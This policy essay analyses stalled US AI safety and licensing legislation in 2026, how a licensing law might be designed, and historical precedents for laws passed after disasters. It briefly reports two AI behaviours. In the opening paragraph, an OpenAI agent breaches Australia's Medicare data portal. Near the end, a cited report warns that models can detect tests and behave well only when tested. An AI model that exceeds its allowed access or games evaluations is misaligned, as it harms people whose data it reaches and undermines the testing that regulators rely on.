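An incident in Australia came closest to being a focusing event. In November the trade publication Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June, and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australians had reason to be angry about both the breach, since most of them depend on Medicare, and the delay. By November their government was planning tighter rules.

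The Medicare breach, which did most of its damage abroad, carried much less weight in Washington because nobody could tell American voters that it had put their own records at risk. Thalidomide had also done most of its damage abroad, and few Americans paid attention until they learned that American doctors had handed out the tablets.

### A resignation and a call to slow down

On Tuesday, September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he was worried about unsafe development and about people underestimating the technology, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people. The News International's *Anthropic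 insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported more than 100 million views, which is probably more accurate because one person can view a post several times.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also went public that week.

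Coxon's resignation was sudden, and senators read about it at the same time as everyone else, but it harmed nobody. He was predicting a disaster, as well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton had before him. Warnings are also easier to dispute than accidents, because other experts can contradict them. The genetic engineering bills of 1977 also rested on scientists' warnings, and they lost support when the scientists lowered their estimate of the risk. In 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger from the start.

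On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry had to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed the same day. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never had an industry or a chief executive ask for regulation, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2026 three rivals asked for restraint on the same day and could point to recent incidents at their companies.

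President Trump was struck by the same thing but took it as a sign that the warnings were false. Two days later he asked on his social network when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

The call had its clearest effect on people who were already working on a bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, said he spoke that night with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, about a path forward for the legislation they were writing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) notes that the bill built on an earlier one that Thune and Klobuchar had already gotten through committee in the previous Congress. The proposal therefore came before Coxon's resignation, as Kingdon would have expected, and The News International gave the resignation too much credit for bringing three senators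 from opposite ends of the debate together on one bill.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". The crises that the AP and Solender compared with the AI debate had already hurt many people before Congress acted. The financial system was close to collapse in 2008, and people were dying of COVID-19 in 2020. On September 29 Senator Brian Schatz, who cosponsored Warner's AI bill, told reporters that the Senate should return before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event". Otherwise, he thought Congress should take up the subject after the election, so even one of the bill's sponsors did not think the events so far were serious enough to change the calendar.

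### From momentum to standstill

On September 10, Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. The main negotiators were Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed over how far the bill should go, although it was still the most likely way for Congress to act that year.

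Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis expect a proposal to have a better chance when its champion holds an elected leadership position, and the bill had that unusual advantage in Thune, who largely controls what the Senate votes on. But he did not sound ready to schedule a vote. On September 15 he told reporters that the bill was the "right approach" and that they would see whether it got "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution ready for a vote and mentioned the short time left and other priorities. Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup but wondered whether the two parties would agree. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch that day had not covered AI regulation in any depth.

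By the next morning, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the election as essentially shut. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent that day for a much narrower bill requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their own systems. He thought it was the only idea that could pass soon. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it.

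Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on September 29 that their talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He said that without agreement between the parties, any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. He and Klobuchar had still not published a text, so other senators had nothing to sign on to.

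Later that day Warner tried to bypass the negotiators by asking the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his own bill. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Warner told the Senate that he had pared it down as far as possible, and that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could stand still.

Cruz objected, which defeated the request. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said the bill had to address what he called the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate hastily or without both parties involved.

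Cruz's first reason was serious. In June Commerce officials had taken a product off the market with a letter that gave no details of their concern, and a senator of either party could reasonably hesitate to give the department more power without a court to check it. The complaint about haste is harder to accept. In July Warner had introduced a different bill that would have required government testing of the most advanced models, according to *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026). The Senate had been discussing AI safety since 2023, and a 2024 report by a bipartisan group of senators had recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards over three years, but little came of it.

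Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after November 3 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate passed two of his other bills that week, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

### Why the bills stopped

Trump's opposition was the largest obstacle. On September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The June export controls gave that second claim some support.

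The president's posts mattered even before any bill reached his desk. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so a bill that every Democrat supported would still have needed 13 Republicans to reach 60 votes. Weeks before an election, those 13 would have been voting for something their party's leader had called a hoax. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina openly disagreed with the word "hoax", but he was retiring, and he still wanted regulation to start with the industry. Hawley was the main exception. On September 29, in the Washington Post, he called for mandatory testing of models before release.

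In the House, the obstacle was Speaker Mike Johnson, who did not commit to bringing any AI bill to the floor. He said that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, though none of the leading bills would have imposed one. The most detailed of them, the FRONTIER Act, was sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican like Johnson, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

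Congress also had little time. The House was due to leave at the end of the week after the executives' call for a six-week recess, returning after the election. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. After September 11, Congress took just over six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, even with the president pushing for it and the parties largely united. A complicated AI bill was very unlikely to pass in one week with the president against it.

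The parties also disagreed about preemption. The draft from Thune's group would have overridden state AI laws, Stan reported, and Cruz treated this as a condition of any federal standard. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She also wanted independent testing, and she was not part of the talks. Some Republicans had doubts too. When Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned the 2025 moratorium, she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal protections for children and privacy online, according to StateScoop.

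Finally, the senators who wanted a law were working on three different proposals. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating in private over a duty for companies to take reasonable care. Warner, Schatz and Kim wanted a safety board. Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a vote on their own testing bill. The rivalry between the first two groups did the most damage, because Cruz could reject Warner's bill and truthfully say he was working on another. It also divided the Democrats, since Klobuchar was negotiating with Cruz, who had blocked Warner.

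The recess was a smaller obstacle than the others. On its own, it would have given the negotiators time to finish the bill and bring it to a vote in November. But Cruz and Klobuchar still disagreed about what the bill should do, and Kennedy doubted that the lame-duck session would be any easier. The president's position also gave senators less reason to agree, because they would have been taking a political risk for a bill he might veto.

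### Where the pressure went instead

The response to the warnings came from the White House. On September 15, three days after the executives' call, Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to a meeting. It took place on September 29, the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill. The guests included Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

Trump had promised that day never to "stifle" AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). After the lunch he announced the voluntary accord and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When a reporter asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Johnson spoke of keeping "steady hands at the wheel" and promised further deliberation but not a bill.

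The accord could help close the window in one of the ways Kingdon described. Amodei and Altman had called for action, and within three weeks the president could say that their companies had agreed to some. The signed text included a statement that turning the commitments into law "may make sense" over time, which left a small opening for legislation. Altman meanwhile offered evidence that companies could restrain themselves. OpenAI had halted a new model's release over safety concerns the day before, and he said on television that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

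The companies were heading toward some of the largest stock market listings in history, and Schatz asked in reply on the Senate floor whether anyone trusted them to regulate themselves instead of maximizing the value of those listings. His concern about incentives was reasonable, but halting one release is more than most industries have offered before Congress regulated them.

### What voters told pollsters

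In a poll that the Associated Press and the research center NORC published on October 8, 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans. Eight percent said it was developing too slowly.

In a September Quinnipiac poll about the danger that executives had been describing, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Because that figure combines mild and strong concern, it measures how widespread the worry is better than how strong it is. In November, the research site Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

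None of these poll questions mentioned a license, an agency or a bill. A person who thinks AI is developing too fast might want the government to approve each model, want stronger protection for jobs, or expect nothing useful from Washington. Supporters of licensing can cite the polls as evidence of a favorable mood, but not as evidence that voters want their particular proposal.

Broad support did not force a vote, partly because few voters were likely to choose a candidate on this issue. Voters were more immediately worried about prices. In early October, another AP-NORC poll found that only 17 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living. A candidate who addressed voters' complaints about grocery bills could be vague about frontier models with little political risk.

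Voters also had little to hold against any member of Congress. Members of both parties told the AP that the country needed more guardrails, and they could say so at no political risk because their leaders never put a bill to a vote. Warner's unanimous consent request did not produce a roll call either. When it failed, Cruz was the only senator on record as objecting, and he will not face voters again until 2030.

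Bills on AI can advance when the victims are easy to picture. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to protect children from AI chatbots, according to *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Its sponsors included Warner, Hawley, Blumenthal and the Alabama Republican Katie Britt. Parents could describe what a chatbot had done to their child, while the harm from frontier models was still mostly hypothetical. But a committee vote is only an early step, and a separate bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly.

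CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, and voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. Residents mostly object to the utility bills, water use and pollution, so the results are little evidence of how voters view licensing. They do show that many voters will act against the AI industry when they can vote on a specific question.

### Campaign money and the midterms

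The AI industry had prepared for the election long before Coxon resigned. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It wanted a single national framework in place of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These figures cover money the groups raised or received, not what each side finally spent on the races.

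Even so, the two amounts help explain the caution in Congress. A member who sponsored a strict bill could expect well-funded opposition, though in 2026 the member could also hope for some money from the other side. In 2023, the companies that called for licensing had not put comparable sums behind candidates who might enact it. Because the companies were split, no one could claim to speak for the whole industry.

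Several Democrats made AI part of their campaigns. Warner had treated it as a defining issue of his reelection race since at least July, helped by Virginia's many data centers. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia told a rally in September of the "crushing weakness of our politics" compared with what was at stake. Barack Obama urged Democrats who hoped to run for president to develop a clear plan on AI.

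By early October, AI industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). On November 3, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and they will take control in January 2027.

The midterm result is not good evidence of support for AI regulation, because the party that holds the White House usually loses seats in a midterm and voters were unhappy about prices. But several of the people who stopped the bills in September will lose their positions. Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Representative Ted Lieu had already suggested to his party's leaders that a Democratic House should set up a bipartisan select committee on AI.

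The change will also have a drawback for the bills' supporters, because Thune, the most powerful Republican working on a safety bill, will lose control of the Senate's schedule. Trump will still be president and able to veto any bill a Democratic Congress sends him.

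## What shapes the design of a licensing law

The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 will choose which AI bills get a vote, but they will have less say over what a licensing bill contains. Its contents will depend on the existing drafts, which agency can take on licensing, what happens when it misses a deadline, what the largest companies want, what judges will allow, and what anyone knows how to test.

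### The draft that is ready

Legislators in a hurry use bill text that already exists, as Congress did in 1962 when it added the FDA's testing rules to Kefauver's stalled bill on drug prices. At the end of 2026, two of the most complete federal texts are the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, and neither would require licenses for models. The 2023 framework calls for licenses but is too vague for staff to copy into a bill.

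After a disaster, the quickest way to create a licensing requirement would probably be to amend the FRONTIER Act. Its licensed verifiers already judge whether the largest developers have reduced their risks enough. Adding one sentence could bar a release until the verifier approved it, which would turn the review into premarket approval. But a private firm that the developer chooses and pays would then make the decision, and few people would design a licensing system that way from scratch.

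Draft bills improve when people can criticize them before there is a chance to pass them. According to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption provision in the June draft, and the sponsors then narrowed it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", called the July bill the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced.

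This process can leave mistakes in the law. To fix the FRONTIER Act, King would count a company as "very large" if it passes either the revenue test or the spending test, and would let officials lower the computing threshold as well as raise it. He would also cover any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities, however much computing power went into it. These changes are easy now, but later a sponsor trying to hold 60 senators together might refuse to reopen the text.

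OpenAI wants Congress to start from the state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote for the company that California, New York and Illinois were moving the country toward a common baseline. None of the three states' laws requires a license, so a federal law based on them would start with disclosure requirements.

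How a law is drafted also affects which parts take effect first. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan of the same name, points out that Congress can preempt state law immediately, while testing methods and qualified assessors may take years to develop. In the meantime, companies could face neither state nor federal rules. A licensing bill could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the agency is ready to issue licenses.

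### The agency and its committee

The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and its safety work suffered. Most current AI proposals would create a similar conflict by putting the Commerce Department in charge, since its main job is to help American business. Commerce would administer the FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' plan, and run Warner's safety board. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's own proposal would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model.

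Commerce can at least start quickly, because it already runs export controls and CAISI. But CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over as acting director, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which makes promotion part of its name.

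ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center in November as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Such a center could not judge every frontier model before release. An agency that answers to the White House could also favor the president's friends, which was the critics' main worry about the June export controls.

More money would help. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends close to $1 billion a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a separate Obernolte bill to write CAISI into law. Khan thinks computing power would be a minor cost, because testing a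 model takes far less of it than training one. The main costs would be experts whom AI companies also want to hire and secure computers for classified work.

The Energy Department, which Hawley and Blumenthal prefer, already has secure computers and weapons scientists, who would be useful for judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. But the department inherited much of the old commission's work, and it also builds and uses AI for its own research, so it would not be a neutral judge either.

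A new agency could have safety as its only duty, but it would have to hire its entire staff, and Congress could not be sure of keeping it independent. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to fire the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

King suggests that CAISI develop the tests and other officials decide on licenses and enforcement. This would protect the testers from some pressure, since they would not be the ones delaying a product. But it would protect them less if both groups answered to the same commerce secretary.

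The choice of agency also influences which committees handle the bill and oversee the agency afterwards. King notes that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. When a bill goes to two committees, either chair can stall it. After enactment, though, two committees would be less likely than one to become as protective of the industry as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was.

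### When the regulator does not answer

Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new drug if the regulator did not object, but the 1962 amendments required the regulator's approval first. An AI licensing law would need to make the same choice about what happens when the regulator does not act.

Suppose Congress gives the agency 45 days to review a model. Calder, the imaginary company from earlier examples, files on April 17 for a release on June 1. The agency's testers are busy with a rival's model until May 10 and then need 35 days for Calder's, so they will finish on June 14, 13 days after their deadline.

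If the law allows release by default, Calder launches on June 1. On June 14 the testers might find that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Customers would have had the model for 13 days by then, and the agency would need a separate power to withdraw it. If Calder had published the weights, the agency could not get them back.

If the law bars release by default, Calder waits until June 14 or later. If the model turns out to be harmless, Calder has lost 13 days of sales, worth $260 million at $20 million a day, for nothing.

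Whether the wait is worth it depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how much harm it could do in the meantime. If one such model in a hundred is dangerous, the wait is worth it only if a dangerous model would do more than $26 billion of damage in those 13 days. If the damage would be $1 billion, the figure the FRONTIER Act uses to define a catastrophe, the wait is worth it only if more than one model in four is dangerous. These figures are invented and leave out what customers lose by waiting, which would raise both thresholds.

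If a developer publishes a model's weights, the harm can continue for years after the 13 days. A law could therefore allow release by default if the model stays on the developer's computers, and bar it by default if the developer wants to publish the weights.

The default also affects who wants the agency to have enough money. A company gains from overworked testers if silence means approval, but has a reason to lobby for a bigger agency if silence means refusal. Something like this happened with drugs in 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and the agency agreed to meet review deadlines. The median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and by 2018 it took 10.1 months for a standard drug, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. They add that the agency may have saved some of that time by accepting less evidence.

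Khan suggests a middle course, in which a missed deadline gives the agency a limited extension, as the 1938 law did. With 30 extra days, Calder's testers would finish with 17 days to spare. The law would also have to specify when the review period starts. A vague rule would let an AI regulator keep restarting it, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

### What the largest companies want

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. One of the most valuable things a government can do for companies is keep out new competitors, which they cannot legally do themselves. A few companies with a lot at stake can easily organize to get such rules, while each of their customers loses too little to organize against them. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline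 into the market since 1938.

As soon as Sam Altman proposed AI licensing, opponents argued that it would favor established companies. Americans for Prosperity wrote that Altman could easily support licenses because OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars behind it. A start-up with a better product might stay small to avoid the cost of compliance.

Guha and colleagues cite evidence from other industries. One study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. Another found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. A third linked lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state would require licenses in health care. Drugs are expensive to develop for many reasons besides regulation, so their cost is weak evidence about licensing. The lobbying study bears more directly on Stigler's point.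 Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) adds that a licensing requirement could make the public less safe if it stopped smaller groups from doing useful safety research.

The reply is that thresholds exempt small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, King says, the vast majority of AI companies would have no duties at all, and only the biggest spenders would need audits. Few start-ups could afford a frontier training run anyway, so an audit would add little to the barrier they already face. Khan objects that a threshold becomes a "tollbooth" when a growing company tries to join the leaders. The objection is fair as it applies to delays, which hurt a company with one product more than a company with ten.

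Thresholds help open models less. A license that required a developer to monitor its users, or to withdraw a model on command, would in effect forbid publishing the weights of any model above the threshold. Guha and colleagues warn that this would also keep outsiders from finding a model's flaws. Some people would accept these drawbacks for the most dangerous models, but the restriction would also benefit companies that sell access to closed models.

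OpenAI set out the law it wanted in its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Once CAISI had enough staff, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

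OpenAI accepted yearly outside audits, duties to protect unreleased weights, and liability for severe harm. In return, it wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Under its proposal, federal agencies could use only frontier models that had undergone a recognized evaluation. OpenAI also wanted civilian scientists in charge, whereas the president had given the main role to the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

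Stigler's theory fits only part of this. The rule on federal purchases would help companies that can get evaluated quickly. But a company that mainly wanted to shut out rivals would have asked for a licensing requirement, as Altman did in 2023, and OpenAI rejected one in its blueprint. By Stigler's logic, Anthropic, also an established company, had more to gain from a strict rule. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, it proposed a testing system in which the government could block or reverse a release. The rest of the industry was not asking for either plan. NetChoice, a trade group, told the Washington Examiner that audits in the June draft would put developers' trade secrets at risk (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

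The largest companies are likely to have more influence over the details of a licensing law than over whether a license is required. Khan expects their influence to last longest over the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on how to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Developers would supply much of the data. A company that helps decide what counts as dangerous can change the law's effect even if the text stays the same. The agency needs the companies' expertise, so the best protection against company influence is probably to publish the testing methods and let officials decide the final version.

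### What judges would allow

Americans for Prosperity also called licensing a "backhanded attempt to license speech". It asked whether a conservative chatbot would get a license from officials who disliked its answers. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that blocks publication before anyone has shown the material is unlawful.

Maryland once required theaters to submit films to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor had to quickly either grant a license or go to court and prove its case. If a court applied that rule to AI models, Congress could not let an agency hold up a release indefinitely. The agency would have to decide by a short deadline and persuade a judge if it wanted to block the release.

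Courts might not treat an AI model as speech. The closest precedent concerns encryption software. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a government license to publish the code for an encryption method. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Model weights are less like speech than that code was, since no programmer can read them to learn an idea. Early in a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

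A license would be easiest to defend if it depended on what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, and did not regulate opinions. The government could then compare it with a drug license. A rule against publishing weights would probably face the most serious challenge, because it forbids publication itself.

Judges would also decide how much the agency could do with its powers. Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. That year, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. If a licensing law did not define "frontier model" or "adequate safeguards", a company could ask a judge to decide what those terms mean. Congress could still give the agency discretion to update them, but the law would have to say so clearly.

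Senator Cruz said he blocked Warner's bill partly because it gave no role to "independent judges." A law could require the agency to get a judge's order before stopping a release, or it could let the agency act first and the company appeal. Requiring an order protects companies better, but a model could be on sale while the court decides. An appeal does little to protect a company if the court is slow.

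Either approach would work better if the judge had a strict deadline. Secret evidence need not prevent review, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has heard classified cases in private since the late 1970s. A senator who wanted a real check on Commerce would probably start with the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, which companies could challenge only on constitutional grounds.

### What anyone can test

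The 1962 drug law could require proof that a drug works because doctors already knew how to run controlled trials. Guha and colleagues doubted that regulators had a comparable method for AI, and concluded in a 2023 brief that licensing might be infeasible.

Guha and colleagues also doubted that regulators were testing for the right danger. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible germs and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. A useful test would therefore have to measure what a model adds to what people can already find.

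The government can license AI that has one purpose. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995. It has also begun to approve some updates in advance, if the maker describes them in a plan. An AI regulator could use the same method to avoid reviewing every small change to a model.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked whether frontier models would suit drug-style approval, in which a license depends on experiments that meet a minimum standard. They saw several problems. The product is hard to define because developers and customers keep changing it. Nobody can assign sensible probabilities to harms that have never happened. The risks can spread beyond the user, and many companies may help build and run one system. But they thought better tests and experience with milder rules could solve some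 of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, gives a more hopeful assessment and lists steps for governments to take before they begin approving models.

Testing has improved since then. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all warned that their models were near, or might have reached, the companies' own danger thresholds. But the report calls evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc" and warns that models can often detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during a test could get a license it should not have.

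In June 2026, Khan found no agreed method for measuring even a model's ability to hack or help with weapons, although CAISI was already testing models. There was no accepted measure at all for recursive self-improvement or for a model escaping human control.

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic defended the model by comparing it with weaker ones already on sale. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this comparison, which they call marginal risk, but officials had never published a standard that accepted or rejected it. To avoid similar disputes, a licensing law would need to specify what the regulator should compare a new model with.

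The tests of 2025 and 2026 weaken one of Guha's objections. A regulator does not need to foresee every use of a model if the license depends on a few specific dangers. Hacking is the best candidate for such a license, because testers can give a model real software and see whether it breaks in. Biology is harder, since nobody can safely test the last steps of making a virus. The objections still hold for loss of control. A law passed soon should therefore probably start with the dangers that officials can test and let the agency add others later.

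### Whether early choices last

Bommasani and colleagues argue that early design decisions last, citing the internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small group of researchers who trusted one another. Specialists were warning about computer security by the 1970s, but the basic design stayed the same. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network, but it spread out of control and compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them in a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix once businesses depended on the network.

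Engineers cannot easily change a protocol that millions of machines share, but Congress can amend a law whenever it has the votes. The comparison with protocols therefore fits testing standards and reporting formats better than it fits a statute.

Tobacco is a closer precedent. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the first federal rule, in 1966, required a mild warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for the mild version, and weak federal regulation then preempted stronger state efforts. The FRONTIER Act's permanent preemption could also block stronger state efforts, although its audits and emergency power go much further than a warning label.

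American drug and nuclear laws suggest that the design choices in a licensing law last for about 20 years. From 1938 to 1962, companies could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected, and from 1954 to 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Some parts of a licensing law are easier to change than others. Bommasani and colleagues want officials to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its number, so that a law based on computing power could later be based on what a model can do. Congress can give them that power in one sentence. It would find it much harder to move the job to another agency or give power back to the states, because the agency's staff, its committee and the companies would have adapted to the existing rules. If Congress adopts OpenAI's default, it may well keep it until serious harm comes from a model that an overworked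 agency failed to review.

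## When an AI licensing law could pass

Past disasters are the best evidence of how soon an AI licensing law might follow a future one. The table shows, for eight cases, the number of months from the event, or from the news of it, to the law.

| Event | Law | Months | Draft and agency beforehand | Industry's position | What the law required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated antitoxin, St. Louis, 1901 | Biologics Control Act, July 1902 | 8 | No draft; a federal health service | Little sign of resistance | A license for each manufacturer |
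| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 | Both | Expected a law and tried to weaken it | Notification, with a power to block |
| Windscale fire, Britain, 1957 | Nuclear Installations Act, July 1959 | 21 | No inspectorate | State-owned power stations | A license for each site |
| Thalidomide, Britain, 1961 | Medicines Act, October 1968 | 82 | No draft; a voluntary committee from 1963 | Cooperated | A license for each product |
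| Thalidomide story, United States, 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, October 1962 | 3 | Both | Fought the rules on prices | Premarket approval |
| *Exxon Valdez* spill, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 | Both | Kept a low profile | Liability and ship safety rules, no license |
| Plague bacteria by mail, 1995 | Antiterrorism act, April 1996 | 12 | A wider bill; the CDC | No organized industry | Registration to ship germs, which worked as a license |
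| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Bioterrorism act, June 2002 | 8 | Earlier rules; the CDC | No organized industry | Registration to possess germs |

Seven of the eight laws passed within two years, and the median was 10 months. Britain's Medicines Act took almost seven years, partly because a voluntary scheme was already working. The White House accord of September 2026 could delay an American AI law in the same way.

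The fastest law was also one of the strictest, so waiting longer did not produce tougher rules. Having a draft and an agency helped, but the oil spill law had both and still took 17 months.

The table cannot show how likely a disaster is to produce a law, because it includes only disasters that were followed by new rules. It also omits laws passed without a disaster, such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

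### How often disasters lead to laws

Mass shootings in the United States are frequent enough for researchers to measure their effect on legislation. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, 2020) compared states over 25 years and found that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in that state by about 15 percent in the following year. After a mass shooting, Republican legislatures passed more laws that loosened gun restrictions, but the study found no significant effect on the laws Democratic legislatures passed.

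Congress has responded even less often. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a Senate amendment to expand background checks got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress passed no major gun law until June 2022, a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and that law was modest.

Guns divide the parties more than AI does, so Congress's response to cyberattacks may be a better guide. In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax revealed that hackers had taken the personal data of about 147 million Americans. Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit files but did not pass a general data security law. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast, and drivers lined up for gasoline. Ten months later Congress required operators of critical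 infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours, but it did not require anyone to get a license. Judging by this record, an incident-reporting law is the most likely response if the first big AI disaster is a hacking attack.

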